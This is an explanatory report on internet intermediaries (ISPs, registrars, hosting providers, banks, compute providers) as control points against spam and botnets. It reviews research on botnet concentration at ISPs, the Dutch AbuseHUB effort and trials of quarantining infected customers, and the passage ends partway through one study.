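# Internet intermediaries as security control points: ISPs, registrars, payment processors and compute providers

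## What is an intermediary, and what makes it a useful control point?

An internet intermediary is a company whose service people use to reach each other or to trade, and which is neither the wrongdoer nor the victim when somebody abuses that service. Internet service providers (ISPs), which sell internet access to homes and businesses, are intermediaries, as are companies that register domain names, rent out servers or process card payments. *Security Reputation Metrics* (Korczyński and Noroozian, 2023) also includes search engines, cloud providers and social networks. An intermediary is a control point if much of a harmful activity passes through it and it can detect or stop that activity.

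Much of the research on control points began with spam and botnets (networks of infected machines that a criminal controls remotely). Around 2010, groups at Delft University of Technology and the University of California measured which companies the spam and its revenue passed through. Similar reasoning now appears in proposals to govern AI with the help of compute providers, which are companies that make large amounts of computing hardware available, usually as a cloud service.

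### One spam message, from a home computer to a bank

A single sale through spam depends on many separate companies. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues) traced one sale from the email to the parcel. It began on 27 October 2010, when the Grum botnet delivered an email advertising Viagra. Botnets sent roughly 80 to 90 percent of all spam in those years, according to estimates collected in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010). The sending machine is typically a computer in a home or small firm, and its owner often does not know it is infected. Everything the computer sends passes through the owner's ISP, which can filter or suspend the connection.

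The spam email contained a picture of pills and their prices, which linked to a web address ending in .ru. Somebody had registered the domain name with a Russian registrar nine days earlier. A registrar sells domain names to the public, sometimes through resellers, while a registry keeps the master list for an ending such as .ru or .com and sets the rules for registering names under it. Either can suspend a name. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, accredits registrars, and its guide *Domain Name Industry* puts their number at more than a thousand. ICANN does not consider itself responsible for spam, website content or financial transactions, so a complaint about a spammer's shop has to go to a company below ICANN, such as the registrar.

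For the domain name to lead to the shop, the spammers needed a name server, which translates the name into a numerical address, and a web server, which delivers the shop's pages. The name server was in China and the web server was in Brazil. Hosting providers rent out such servers and can remove a page or switch off a server. Some charge more for bulletproof hosting, which comes with a promise to ignore complaints.

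The shop traded as Pharmacy Express, one of the brands of a Russian affiliate programme called Mailien. An affiliate programme runs online shops, arranges payment and delivery, and pays outside advertisers, including spammers, a commission, typically 30 to 50 percent of the sale. The programme is part of the illegal business, so it does not count as an intermediary here, although it depends on several.

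At checkout, the buyer moved to a payment page on a server in Turkey and entered a card number. Banco de España's *What's behind a card payment?* (2025) lists four parties to an ordinary card payment: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the merchant, and the acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on the merchant's behalf. In the Pharmacy Express sale, the acquiring bank was Azerigazbank, in Baku. Merchants often also hire a payment processor to handle the technical exchange with the bank. A card network such as Visa or Mastercard sets the rules for both banks and can fine or expel a bank that breaks them. In this arrangement, the network does not issue cards or serve merchants itself. The pills arrived ten days after the order, in a padded envelope from a supplier in Chennai, India.

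### Why attention moved to the companies in between

Owners of infected computers often fail to clean them because much of the harm falls on other people. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's decision places on others without any payment to reflect it. Because decision-makers ignore these effects, they do too much that harms others and too little that protects them. In *Economics of Malware*, a working paper for the OECD, van Eeten and Bauer (2008) observe that malware writers deliberately kept the effects on the infected machine small and often aimed their attacks at other targets. The owner of a computer that sends spam all night may therefore not notice anything wrong.

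Their paper is based on 41 interviews with 57 professionals in 2007, so it mostly records how companies saw their own position. One ISP said that when it sold email virus filtering as a paid extra, no more than 10 percent of its customers bought it. The ISP then included the filter in everyone's normal subscription and expected, without calculating it, that this would leave it better off.

The externality account needs some qualification, because an unprotected machine is open to every kind of malicious software, including the kind that searches for its owner's personal information. Van Eeten and Bauer therefore argue that owners have a strong reason to secure their machines but do not perceive it. Van Eeten and colleagues consider campaigns to inform owners useful but insufficient. Part of the explanation may be that many home users find security tools too complex and that the tools only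 partly work.

Criminals are also hard to reach because they work across borders, while a police force has powers in only one country. The Pharmacy Express sale involved Russia, China, Brazil, Turkey, Azerbaijan and India. Levchenko and colleagues note that affiliate programmes have proved difficult to combat directly, although police with sufficient jurisdiction have closed some. The trade had also split into specialisms, so arresting one specialist would leave the others in business. Around 2000 a spammer might have handled the mailing, the website, the payments and the customer service alone. By 2010 botnet operators were renting their machines to spammers, who advertised shops run by others.

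But specialists depend on paying customers and on suppliers, some of which are lawful companies. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues write in *Priceless* that spam campaigns would make no economic sense without purchases, which is why one line of research shifted its focus from blocking the advertisements to the payment networks behind them.

Lawful companies have addresses, managers and a reason to keep trading under the same name. Van Eeten and colleagues describe the well-known ISPs as "identifiable, reachable and stable enough" for regulation or some form of collaboration. They found that 50 ISPs accounted for over half of the addresses sending spam worldwide. In remarks republished by the internet policy research group IGP, Michel van Eeten said that people deal with these companies every day and that they are "more approachable" than the dubious providers in the news.

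This argument holds only where the harm passes through established companies. There are also "grey" and "rogue" ISPs, and many small, short-lived ones that a regulator could not easily survey. If most infected machines were on those networks, an agreement with the large, established ISPs would achieve little. The Delft study tested this for spam and does not extend its result to other crimes. It gives bulletproof hosting as an example of a business that thrives because one bad provider is enough to sustain it.

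### Five tests for a control point

The five tests below are for judging whether one intermediary is a better control point than another. They are an editorial summary of considerations from different parts of the research, and no single study lists all five.

1. How much of the harm passes through the company?
2. Can the company see the harm, and can it stop it?
3. How much money and time must the wrongdoer spend to replace the company?
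4. Does the company have a reason to act?
5. What does its action cost innocent people?

An intermediary's share of the harm is not enough to judge its value as a control point, because losing one with a smaller share can hurt an attacker more if it is harder to replace. Share is, however, the easiest of the five to measure, and it produces striking figures. Suppose a gang runs 100 fraudulent shops, each earning $1 an hour, and one hosting provider carries 90 of them. When the provider throws them out, the gang restores its copies on a rented server elsewhere within an hour for $30. With $90 in lost sales, the total loss is $120. Now suppose that a bank handles payments for only 30 of the shops, but the gang needs 15 days and $500 in fees to find another. If the bank withdraws, the gang loses $10,800 in sales over those 360 hours, or $11,300 with the fees. The bank carries a third as much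 of the harm as the hosting provider, but its withdrawal costs the gang more than 90 times as much.

The result depends on the gang having no second bank in reserve. If it could send the 30 shops' payments through an account it already held, the interruption might last an hour there too. How hard it is to replace an intermediary therefore depends on the market and the wrongdoer's preparations as much as on the company that acts.

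Levchenko and colleagues likewise divide the damage from losing a supplier into the cost of obtaining an equivalent and the revenue lost in the meantime. Registrars were a weak control point because they were easy to replace, even though a single one had sold almost 40 percent of the domain names that spam advertised in their data. Many domain names cost under a dollar each in bulk, and there were about 900 registrars for generic endings such as .com. Hosting was similarly cheap to replace. Banks were harder to replace, since just three handled payments for over 95 percent of the goods and a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange.

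Detecting harm and stopping it are separate abilities, and a company may have only one of them. An ISP can cut off an infected customer, but it has to know which customers are infected. Many ISPs learn this from complaints by other networks, but one told van Eeten and Bauer that such complaints covered only a small percentage of the compromised machines it could detect itself. Some European ISPs interpreted privacy law so strictly that they barely monitored their own networks and relied heavily on outside reports. By contrast, anyone can show a registrar a fraudulent page, but unless the registrar also hosts the site, it can't remove that page and can only suspend the whole domain name.

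Suspending a domain name harms few innocent people if a criminal registered it for abuse, but if it belongs to a legitimate owner whose website was hacked, suspension takes the whole site away from its visitors. *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Technical Report* (Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues, 2022), written for the European Commission, found that about 25 percent of the domain names used for phishing, the theft of personal details through fake websites, probably belonged to owners who had been hacked, based on data from 2021. In those cases the hosting provider could instead remove the offending page and repair the weakness that let the attacker in, so the right control point for phishing can vary from one web address to another.

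Whether intermediaries have any reason to act is more contested. A committee of the UK House of Lords concluded in 2007 that ISPs had no reason to act and had a reason not to, because customers who lose their connection call the help line. A medium-sized ISP told van Eeten and Bauer that each incoming call cost it EUR 8 on average and each outgoing call EUR 16, and other ISPs confirmed costs in that range. But infections also produce calls, even if the ISP does nothing about them. An ISP that tolerates spam also risks being put on a blacklist, a list of addresses from which other companies' mail servers refuse email. At one medium-sized ISP, fraudsters opened over a thousand email accounts and began sending spam, and the company's outgoing mail servers were soon on blacklists. Customers whose email no longer arrived made 30,000 calls, which at EUR 8 each would have cost the ISP EUR 240,000.

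The episode also bears on the last of the five tests. The blacklists blocked the email of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, which gave the ISP a powerful reason to deal with the fraudsters.

On the House of Lords' claim, the interviews seem to me to be decisive only in part.

The evidence that ISPs have reasons to act comes from companies that agreed to discuss their security, which were probably better than average. Van Eeten and Bauer conclude that the incentives usually favor security but are often too weak. Korczyński and Noroozian add that they are weak partly because customers cannot tell how secure a provider is, so they choose by price or speed, and partly because other people bear most of the harm from the crime that passes through it. A bulletproof host has the opposite incentive, since its customers pay it not to act.

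### Being able to act and being obliged to

A company could pass all five tests and still have no duty to act. Van Eeten and colleagues write that ISPs' ability to reduce the threat from botnets does not mean that they should, because ISPs are not the source of the externality and would bear substantial costs in dealing with it. They decline to claim that ISPs should contact every owner of an infected machine, and leave that decision to policymakers who can weigh the costs to ISPs, customers and society.

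Van Eeten and Bauer reject the usual argument for a duty, which compares malicious software to pollution and holds that polluters will pollute less if they have to pay. A factory profits from the production that pollutes a river, so charging it for the damage leads it to adjust its output. But the people who profit from malicious software are criminals operating outside the market, who can't be charged in this way. Van Eeten and Bauer conclude that the industry as a whole, or society, should carry part of the cost, as society already does when it pays for the police.

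The same paper offers a better argument for placing some of the burden on intermediaries, which is that costs do less damage when they fall on somebody who can reduce them. An online shop that buys protection against botnet attacks can do nothing about the botnet itself. An ISP that suffers from its customers' infections can quarantine the infected machines or block the channel through which they send spam. If it can do this more cheaply than the customers could protect themselves, everybody may gain. An intermediary's ability to reduce harm is therefore relevant to whether it should be obliged to act, but doesn't settle whether the law should impose a duty, for instance by making ISPs liable for infected machines.

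It also leaves open who should pay. In Germany, the government funded a call centre to which ISPs could send customers who needed help with an infected computer. The ISPs were still the ones who could identify those customers, but they no longer had to pay for the expensive support calls.

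## Are infected machines concentrated in a few internet providers?

The case for working with established ISPs assumes that most infected machines are on ISPs' networks, rather than in universities, offices or data centres, and that most of those machines are on the networks of established ISPs. Van Eeten and colleagues tested these assumptions in 2010 and knew of no earlier test. Three of the five researchers worked at Delft, in the Netherlands, but their data was global, and only 6 of the 200 ISPs they examined were Dutch.

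### How the study counted infected machines

Nobody has a complete list of infected machines. Researchers can infiltrate a botnet and record which machines connect to it, which is accurate but covers only one botnet out of hundreds. They can also watch from outside for signs of infection, such as a machine sending spam, which covers many botnets at once but is less accurate.

Van Eeten and colleagues used spam to look for infected machines. Co-author Dave Rand, of the security company Trend Micro, had records from a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had ever published or used for real correspondence. Any email that arrives there is almost certainly spam. From 2005 to 2008 the trap logged 63 billion messages from about 138 million IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. The study calls these addresses "sources" and treats each as a sign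 of at least one infected machine.

Some sources were probably spammers' own servers rather than infected machines. There were probably few of these, because spammers who pay for servers tend to use fresher mailing lists, which would not include an old and obscure trap. Focusing on ISPs' networks also excluded many servers. The undercount of infected machines is harder to correct, because a spam trap cannot detect a machine that criminals use only to steal passwords.

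The researchers then had to find the company behind each address. A database gave them the country and the autonomous system, a block of the internet that one operator runs under one number. They used historical records because addresses change hands. No database linked autonomous systems to ISPs, so they matched them by hand, starting from a commercial directory of 200 ISPs in 40 countries. The countries were the 30 OECD members and ten associated countries, including Brazil, China, India and Russia. In each country, the researchers worked down the list of autonomous systems that sent the most spam and looked for their owners in the directory, stopping at a cut-off such as 95 percent of the country's spam. If one ISP had since bought another, they counted both networks under the current owner, which makes the earlier years look slightly more concentrated than they were.

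### Half of the sources at 50 companies

The 200 ISPs accounted for 63 to 69 percent of sources worldwide, depending on the year, and for 77 to 82 percent within their own 40 countries. *Botnet Mitigation and the Role of ISPs* (Asghari, 2010), a master's thesis that uses the same data, puts the share within those countries at about 80 percent. The other sources there were at smaller ISPs, hosting providers, universities and companies with their own networks. The share varied widely by country. In 2008, ISPs had over 96 percent of the sources in Israel, Turkey and Italy but only about 42 percent in Canada, perhaps because Canada has a large hosting industry.

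A few of the 200 ISPs had most of the group's sources. In 2008, the top 10 accounted for around 30 percent of sources worldwide and the top 50 for over half. The other 150 added only 8 percentage points. Estimates of the number of ISPs at the time ranged from 4,000 to 100,000, so the top 50 were at most 1.25 percent of all ISPs.

These figures come from the version presented at a workshop in 2010. Later that year the OECD published a longer version by van Eeten and colleagues, which adds data for 2009. Computerworld reported the size of the longer version's dataset, and *OECD Study Nudges World Broadband ISPs to Crackdown on Botnets and SPAM* (MarkJ, 2010) gives that version's range for the 200 ISPs.

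| | Workshop version | OECD version |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2005–2008 | 2005–2009 |
| Spam messages | 63 billion | 109 billion |
| Sources | 138 million | 170 million |
| Worldwide share of the 200 ISPs | 63–69% | 60–74% |
| Worldwide share of the top 50 ISPs | over half | around half |

The OECD version acknowledges that the problem might move elsewhere if the 50 ISPs did more, but adds that millions of infected machines are much harder to move than the servers that control them, in a passage quoted in iTnews' *Fifty ISPs harbour half the world's zombies*. That is true, but a criminal who loses machines at one ISP can infect new ones at another instead of moving them. The cost of replacing them depends on the cost of new infections, which the spam data cannot show. According to a summary that van Eeten wrote for the Internet Governance Project, infections were roughly stable in the 40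 countries and growing elsewhere, which suggests that criminals could find new machines to infect outside those countries.

### Addresses are not machines

Computers in a home or office often share one IP address, so ten infections may appear as a single source. Some ISPs also change their customers' addresses frequently, so a machine that gets a new address every day could appear as 365 sources in a year.

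Changing addresses clearly inflated some of the counts. The workshop version's statistics include an ISP with 1.13 sources per subscriber in one year, which is hard to explain in any other way. The average was 0.19 sources per subscriber, whereas security researchers typically estimated that about 5 percent of machines were infected at any one time. Part of that gap is expected because a yearly count also includes machines infected for only a few weeks. But sources per subscriber is not an infection rate, and is useful mainly for comparing ISPs.

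The study included two checks. The first was to measure the volume of spam as well as the number of sources. A machine that keeps changing its address sends little spam from each one, while an address shared by many infected machines sends a lot. Other researchers, who had infiltrated a botnet, had already measured how much the relation between machines and addresses varied by country. Their measurements closely matched the spam data, with a correlation of -0.88 with messages per source, where -1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The second check was to repeat the analysis with daily averages, since few machines change their address within 24 hours.

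The main patterns held in both checks, although the concentration is a little weaker when measured by spam volume. The 200 ISPs accounted for 63 to 69 percent of spam sources and sent 50 to 64 percent of the world's spam.

Some ISPs also distort the data by blocking port 25, the channel through which computers deliver email directly to other networks. Customers then have to send email through the ISP's own mail servers, so infected machines can no longer reach the trap directly and their addresses disappear from the data. In various cases, the bots adapted by sending spam through those servers, and the volume returned to its earlier level within about a month. Measuring volume therefore corrects part of the error, but where the volume stayed low, the ISP looks cleaner than it was. The paper accepts this because security guidelines recommend blocking port 25. That seems fair in a ranking of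 spam, but less so in a ranking of infections, since the machines behind the block can still attack websites or steal passwords.

*Internet Service Providers and Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Asghari and colleagues, 2011), a separate study by the same researchers, had better data. It examined the Dutch market for the Netherlands' Ministry of Economic Affairs. Dutch ISPs typically let a customer keep the same address for a year or longer, so counting addresses comes much closer to counting customers. The study also combined the spam trap data with two other datasets, which could include machines that sent no spam. One came from DShield, which collects reports of attempted intrusions. The other came from servers that researchers had set up to receive connections from machines in the Conficker botnet.

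The three datasets together contained 1.1 million Dutch addresses, according to the Internet Governance Project's *ISP security performance and the cost of botnet mitigation* (2011). More than 80 percent belonged to ISPs, and most of the rest to hosting providers and the Dutch academic network. The roughly 900,000 addresses at ISPs represented an estimated 450,000 to 900,000 subscribers, or between 5 and 10 percent of Dutch broadband subscribers with a machine in a botnet at some point in 2009. The Dutch data therefore support the first assumption, that infected machines are mostly on ISPs' networks, and they depend less on spam and are less affected by changing addresses.

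### Large ISPs and careless ISPs

An ISP may have many infected customers because it is large, not because its security is poor. If one ISP has 10 million customers, another has 100,000, and 5 percent of each ISP's customers have an infected machine, the large ISP has 500,000 infected customers and the small one has 5,000. The large ISP would rank far higher on a list of the worst offenders, although its infection rate is the same.

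The large ISP would still be the better control point, because cutting its infection rate from 5 to 4 percent would remove 100,000 infections, 20 times the small ISP's total. A government should look at totals if it wants to reduce infections, and at rates if it wants to know which ISPs are neglecting the problem.

Much of the concentration in the spam data reflects the concentration of customers. In the OECD version, the 200 ISPs have nearly 90 percent of the market in their 40 countries. In the workshop version, they account for 77 to 82 percent of the spam sources in those countries, which is no more than one would expect from their market share. The comparison is rough because the sources also include machines at universities and hosting providers, which are not part of the ISP market. But it gives no sign that the established ISPs were unusually bad.

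The number of subscribers explained only 43 percent of the variation in the number of sources, with both on a logarithmic scale. Among ISPs of similar size, the number of sources typically differed by a factor of about 100, so of two ISPs with 500,000 customers each, one might have 500 sources and the other 50,000. Even within the United States or Germany, where ISPs face the same national laws, the difference was at least tenfold. Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that ISPs have considerable freedom to decide how much they do about botnets.

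Some of the variation may come from the customers. Countries with more pirated software tended to have more infections per subscriber, though this relationship reversed in one of the statistical models. *Post-mortem of a Zombie*, a later Delft study of Conficker, found that unlicensed software and national technological development explained much of the difference between countries. Neither factor would explain a tenfold difference between ISPs in the same country unless they attract very different customers.

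In the Dutch study, one of the three large ISPs had up to three times as many infections per subscriber as another between January 2009 and June 2010. The companies thought their customers were quite similar and attributed the difference to how they dealt with infections. The best performer was the only one with a fully automated system for finding and quarantining infected customers, but three ISPs are too few to test this explanation. The threefold difference is much smaller than the hundredfold difference in the global data, so some of the global variation may come from how ISPs assign addresses. However, the global data also include many more ISPs, and extremes are more likely in a larger group.

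Many of the worst-performing ISPs were the same every year, which would be unlikely if the differences between ISPs were mostly noise. For each year from 2005 to 2008, van Eeten and colleagues listed the 50 ISPs with the most sources, and 34 ISPs were on the list every time. If chance had picked 50 of the 200 ISPs each year, only about one would have been on all four lists. Large ISPs tend to stay large, however, so size alone could produce much of this stability. The lists for sources per subscriber are better evidence because they adjust for size, and 28 ISPs were among the worst 50 on those lists in all four years. The smallest of them had only about 28,600 subscribers. Something lasting about these ISPs was producing high counts, whether it was their security, their customers or the way they assigned addresses.

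### Are the largest ISPs "too big to block"?

Moore, Clayton and Anderson argued in 2009 that very large ISPs escape pressure from other networks because those networks cannot practically cut them off. They called such ISPs "too big to block" and wrote that much of the world's bad traffic came from them. If they are right, large ISPs should have more infections per customer than small ones.

Van Eeten and colleagues found that larger ISPs had slightly fewer infected machines per subscriber. The correlation between an ISP's number of subscribers and its sources per subscriber was -0.17, and for spam volume per subscriber it was -0.18. These relationships are weak and have many exceptions, but they are the opposite of what the argument predicts. An ISP's share of its national market made no difference.

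The paper also reports that an extra 1 percent of subscribers goes with 0.56 percent more sources at small ISPs and 0.43 percent more at large ones. This finding should carry less weight because the numbers are standardised coefficients, which measure effects in standard deviations, not percentages.

Large ISPs may have a bad reputation because lists of the worst offenders don't adjust for size, so the same familiar names keep appearing. Large ISPs may do better because the number of complaints forces them to automate their response, though this is speculation.

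The study did not measure whether large ISPs are exempt from blocking, but its data contradict the inference that such an exemption must make them more careless. An ISP that is too big to block could still deal with infections because automation has made it cheap to do so.

Large ISPs do slightly better than small ones, but they may still contact only a small fraction of customers with infected machines. One ISP with over four million customers told van Eeten and Bauer that it contacted around 1,000 customers a month about infections. If 5 percent of its customers had an infected machine, that would be about 200,000 people, or about 40,000 at 1 percent.

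### Where infected devices are now

The spam data are more than fifteen years old, and botnets have changed since then. Many infected devices are now routers, cameras and television boxes, which criminals use to flood websites with traffic or to hide where their own traffic comes from. The devices are still largely in people's homes, and therefore on ISPs' networks.

Krebs on Security (2025), a news site on computer crime, reported that the Aisuru botnet, which had an estimated 300,000 devices worldwide, was drawing most of its power from devices at US ISPs. The evidence came from logs of an attack on 8 October 2025, provided by Steven Ferguson, an engineer at the Australian ISP Global Secure Layer. Of the 20 networks that sent the most traffic, 11 were US ISPs. Among US companies, AT&T's customers sent the most, followed by those of Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon.

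This fits the earlier finding that a large share of infected machines are on established ISPs' networks, but it is weaker evidence. The logs cover one attack by one botnet, and they measure traffic instead of devices, so a camera on a fast connection counts for more than one on a slow one. They also don't adjust for the size of the ISPs, which are some of the largest in the United States.

The attacks may also have given ISPs a stronger reason to act. Roland Dobbins of the network security company Netscout told Krebs on Security that ISPs now routinely saw their own customers send more than a terabit of attack traffic per second, enough to disrupt service for others. Comcast said its network was coping.

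Larger numbers of devices belong to residential proxy networks, which rent out household internet connections so that customers' traffic appears to come from a home. Aisuru's operators also began renting out hundreds of thousands of devices this way, Krebs on Security later reported. In May 2026, Dutch authorities took down the Asocks network, which had at least 17 million devices worldwide, according to NL Times' *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers* (2026). In July, the FBI seized hundreds of domain names from the proxy service NetNut, which security firms had linked to a botnet of at least two million devices, according to Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026).

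Adding these totals together would count many devices more than once. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an investigation by the Digital Citizens Alliance, a non-profit, which tracked 26 million residential IP addresses over 30 days and found nearly half of them at more than one proxy provider. The Alliance estimates that proxy services use at least 20 million US connections a year, but this is not a count of infections because some people knowingly share their connection for money. None of these reports breaks its total down by ISP, so they don't show whether 50 companies still account for half of the infected devices.

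The Asocks and XCPE botnets show that ISPs are not the only possible control points. Investigators found 200 servers, all in the Netherlands, behind the 17 million devices in Asocks. XCPE consisted of more than 1.3 million television boxes sold with malicious software already on them. Google and other companies dismantled it in November 2026, and Google cut ties with Videostrong, the Chinese manufacturer it held responsible, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). In a case like this, one manufacturer can prevent infections that hundreds of ISPs would otherwise have to find one household at a time.

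Seizing the control servers leaves the vulnerable devices in place. After US authorities shut down a botnet called Rapper Bot in August 2025, Aisuru and other botnets quickly took over its devices. Dobbins said that even after an owner cleaned such a device, something else would generally infect it within minutes. The ISP still connects the device to the internet, but it may find a proxy harder to detect than a machine that sends spam all night. Whittaker (2026) reports in *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* that large ISPs know the proxies are there but cannot see them well, because the criminals' traffic blends in with the household's.

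## What happens when internet providers quarantine infected customers?

The ISP that contacted about 1,000 customers a month was probably reaching at most one in 40 of those with an infected machine. The largest Dutch ISPs, which together had over 90 percent of their market, promised more by signing a covenant to act against botnets on their own networks. They said they already contacted infected customers and sometimes quarantined them. Van Eeten and colleagues accepted in 2010 that this might be true, but there was no data on how often it happened. Later Delft studies supplied some, first by comparing infection rates across countries and then by following individual customers in quarantine.

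### The Dutch agreement and AbuseHUB

An ISP that relies on outsiders to report infections needs a steady supply of reports, so nine Dutch ISPs set up AbuseHUB, a clearing house that collects and processes data on infected machines for its members. The .nl registry SIDN and the national research and education network Surfnet joined them, and the Ministry of Economic Affairs paid part of the cost.

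Comparisons between ISPs seem to have helped. According to Korczyński and Noroozian, figures on infections per subscriber gave Dutch ISPs an incentive to subscribe to feeds of abuse data and deal with the infections. This is plausible, since an ISP can't easily blame its customers when a competitor with similar customers has a third as many infections. But Korczyński and Noroozian do not estimate how much difference the figures made.

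In *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016), Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues examined the results for the ministry. They compared infections per subscriber at ISPs in 60 countries, using six international datasets that included spam trap records and logs of machines that tried to contact captured botnets. The Netherlands ranked among the ten countries with the lowest ISP infection rates in every dataset, and only Finland did consistently better. In 2015, Dutch ISPs had about 7 addresses infected with Conficker per million subscribers on an average day, compared with 145 in Germany and 2 in Finland.

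It is much less clear that AbuseHUB was the reason. In 2011 the Netherlands already had the third-lowest rate of Conficker infections per subscriber among 62 countries, so its ranking had almost no room to improve. Infections fell slightly faster than in comparable countries, but they had also done so before AbuseHUB was operating. The one encouraging sign was that Dutch ISPs' ranking for spam improved significantly around the time of the launch. However, the ISPs were increasing their other efforts in the same period, and the country's overall spam ranking showed no clear trend.

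The evaluation also compared countries elsewhere by whether they had a national anti-botnet initiative, such as the German call centre. Six had long-established initiatives, eight had recent ones and five had none. The countries with long-established initiatives generally ranked best, except for the GameOver Zeus botnet. But some countries without an initiative had fewer infections than some with a long-established one. Governments that start early may also take security seriously in other ways, which could explain the better rankings.

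Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Post-mortem of a Zombie* (2015), a study of the Conficker clean-up after six years. Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, in *User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (2021), summarise it as concluding that national initiatives had no impact on clean-up and that such initiatives need to get ISPs to act. Conficker may be an unfavourable test. Nobody had detected criminals using it for a large attack, so ISPs may have had less reason to remove it than software that sends spam, as van Eeten and colleagues point out in the AbuseHUB evaluation.

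Neither comparison can show whether a national centre is failing or ISPs are ignoring its reports. Finding out requires looking at what ISPs do after they receive a report.

### Inside a walled garden

One of the most forceful steps an ISP can take is to put an infected customer in a walled garden, a quarantine network that allows access to only a few permitted sites. In *Let Me Out!*, Çetin, Altena and colleagues (2018) studied a walled garden at a medium-sized European ISP with several million customers.

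The process begins when the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors botnets, sends the ISP its daily abuse reports, which list infected addresses. The ISP looks up which customers the addresses belong to. It does not quarantine business or mobile customers, and staff may also spare ransomware victims, who already know about the infection and may need the internet to recover their files. The ISP moves most other customers' connections into the walled garden.

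When the customer next tries to browse the web, they see a landing page with information about the infection and how to remove it. They can still open 41 sites, including sites for antivirus tools, Microsoft updates, webmail and online banking.

There are three ways out:

- **Self-release.** The customer fills in a form describing the clean-up and gets the connection back. This option disappears after two quarantines within 30 days.
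- **Assisted release.** The customer contacts the ISP, whose staff may ask for evidence, such as the log of a virus scan, before restoring the connection.
- **Time-out.** The connection returns automatically after 30 days.

A customer can leave quarantine by any of these routes while still infected. The ISP cannot inspect the machine, so it learns that the clean-up failed only if the customer appears in another report.

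Most customers who released themselves from quarantine had removed the infection, even though they could have clicked the button without doing so. Çetin and colleagues followed 1,208 customers whom the ISP quarantined between April and October 2017. They counted a machine as clean if no report of the same infection arrived within 30 days of release. About two-thirds of customers released themselves the first time, and 71 percent of these had removed the infection, compared with 75 percent of those who needed staff to release them. The figure for all customers was 73 percent, including 4 percent who later caught the same infection again.

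Repeat cases went less well. Of the 303 customers who entered quarantine a second time, 53 percent cleaned up, and three customers were quarantined seven times. A few seem to have learned how to leave quarantine without removing the infection. Among customers who released themselves from a second quarantine, those who remained infected typically left in less than four hours, while those who cleaned up for good took about eight.

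Most of these customers had infected PCs, but 275 had Mirai, malicious software that takes over devices such as cameras and video recorders. The study had no comparison group, so the full 73 percent cannot be attributed to quarantine. Some machines would have become clean anyway, for instance when an automatic Windows update removed the infection.

### How much does quarantine add?

In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues did use a comparison group. They followed 220 customers with Mirai infections. Mirai was a sensible choice for testing ISPs because over 87 percent of the infected addresses they observed worldwide were on broadband ISPs' networks.

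The first stage was observational. From June to October 2017, the ISP quarantined 97 customers with its usual message, and 88 percent were clean within 14 days. The researchers then helped rewrite the message as numbered steps with less jargon. From November 2017, they randomly assigned another 123 customers to quarantine with the new message, to an email alone, or to a control group that heard nothing for 14 days.

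To check whether an infection was gone, the researchers combined the Shadowserver reports with data from a honeypot and a darknet. A honeypot imitates vulnerable devices and records who attacks it. A darknet is a range of unused addresses that picks up infected machines as they scan the internet for new victims. If a customer's infection appeared in any of these sources in the 21 days after the trial period, the study counted that customer as never having cleaned up.

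After 14 days, 92 percent of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 77 percent of those who received only an email and 74 percent of a control group that received no notice. The email had no measurable effect. Quarantine raised the share of clean customers by 18 percentage points over the control group and cut the median infection time from 66 hours to 26.

About 37 of the 40 quarantined customers were clean. At the control group's rate, about 30 would have been, a difference of about seven customers. With groups of only 40 and 43, the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 percentage points. The trial is therefore decent evidence that quarantine helps, but weak evidence of how much. It also can't rule out a modest effect of email. The rewritten message did slightly better than the old one, but that difference could also be chance.

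Part of the reason the control group's cleanup rate was so high is that Mirai usually sits in a device's temporary memory, so switching the device off removes it. About 37 percent of the group's infections appeared only once or twice in the darknet data and vanished within an hour. Most customers in two other groups that received no notice were also clean after 14 days, with 74 percent at the ISP's cheaper subsidiary brand and 58 percent on its business network. The business figure may be lower because companies leave their equipment running.

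Restarting a device does not fix the vulnerability that let Mirai in. When the researchers restarted seven vulnerable devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, six were reinfected within 48 minutes, and a router was reinfected in under two. Yet only 5 of the 97 customers from the first stage had another infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues have no satisfactory explanation for this. Customers may have disconnected their devices or reset their routers, but most infections in the control group, which had received no advice, also did not return for at least three weeks.

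Quarantined customers often took steps that were only partly right. About a third told the ISP that they had run a virus scanner on their computer, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40 percent said they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5 percent of customers who received only an email. In interviews, just half of the email group remembered receiving the message.

### Two further comparisons

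Email did better in a study of a related problem. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) covered 1,688 customers whose devices were not necessarily infected but had a vulnerability that let attackers multiply the traffic they sent at a target. The ISP acted on reports of these devices only one day a week. It filled the free places in its walled garden, emailed further customers until it reached a quota, and did nothing about the rest. Because the reports listed addresses in random order, this was close to a randomized trial.

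The groups were much larger than in the Mirai trial, but the comparison probably understates the benefit of notification. Nearly 30 percent of the customers who weren't notified appeared in the reports only once, compared with less than 1 percent of those who were. Some of the devices reported only once had probably just moved to another network, as a laptop does when its owner visits a friend, and the study would count them as fixed.

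The later trial by Rodríguez and colleagues, in 2019, again covered Mirai and involved 177 customers of a Dutch ISP and its subsidiary. The researchers planned three equal groups, but a mail server failed and 43 customers never got their email. The researchers moved them to the control group, which left 59 customers in quarantine, 16 with an email and 102 with no notice. They then interviewed 95 of the 177 by telephone.

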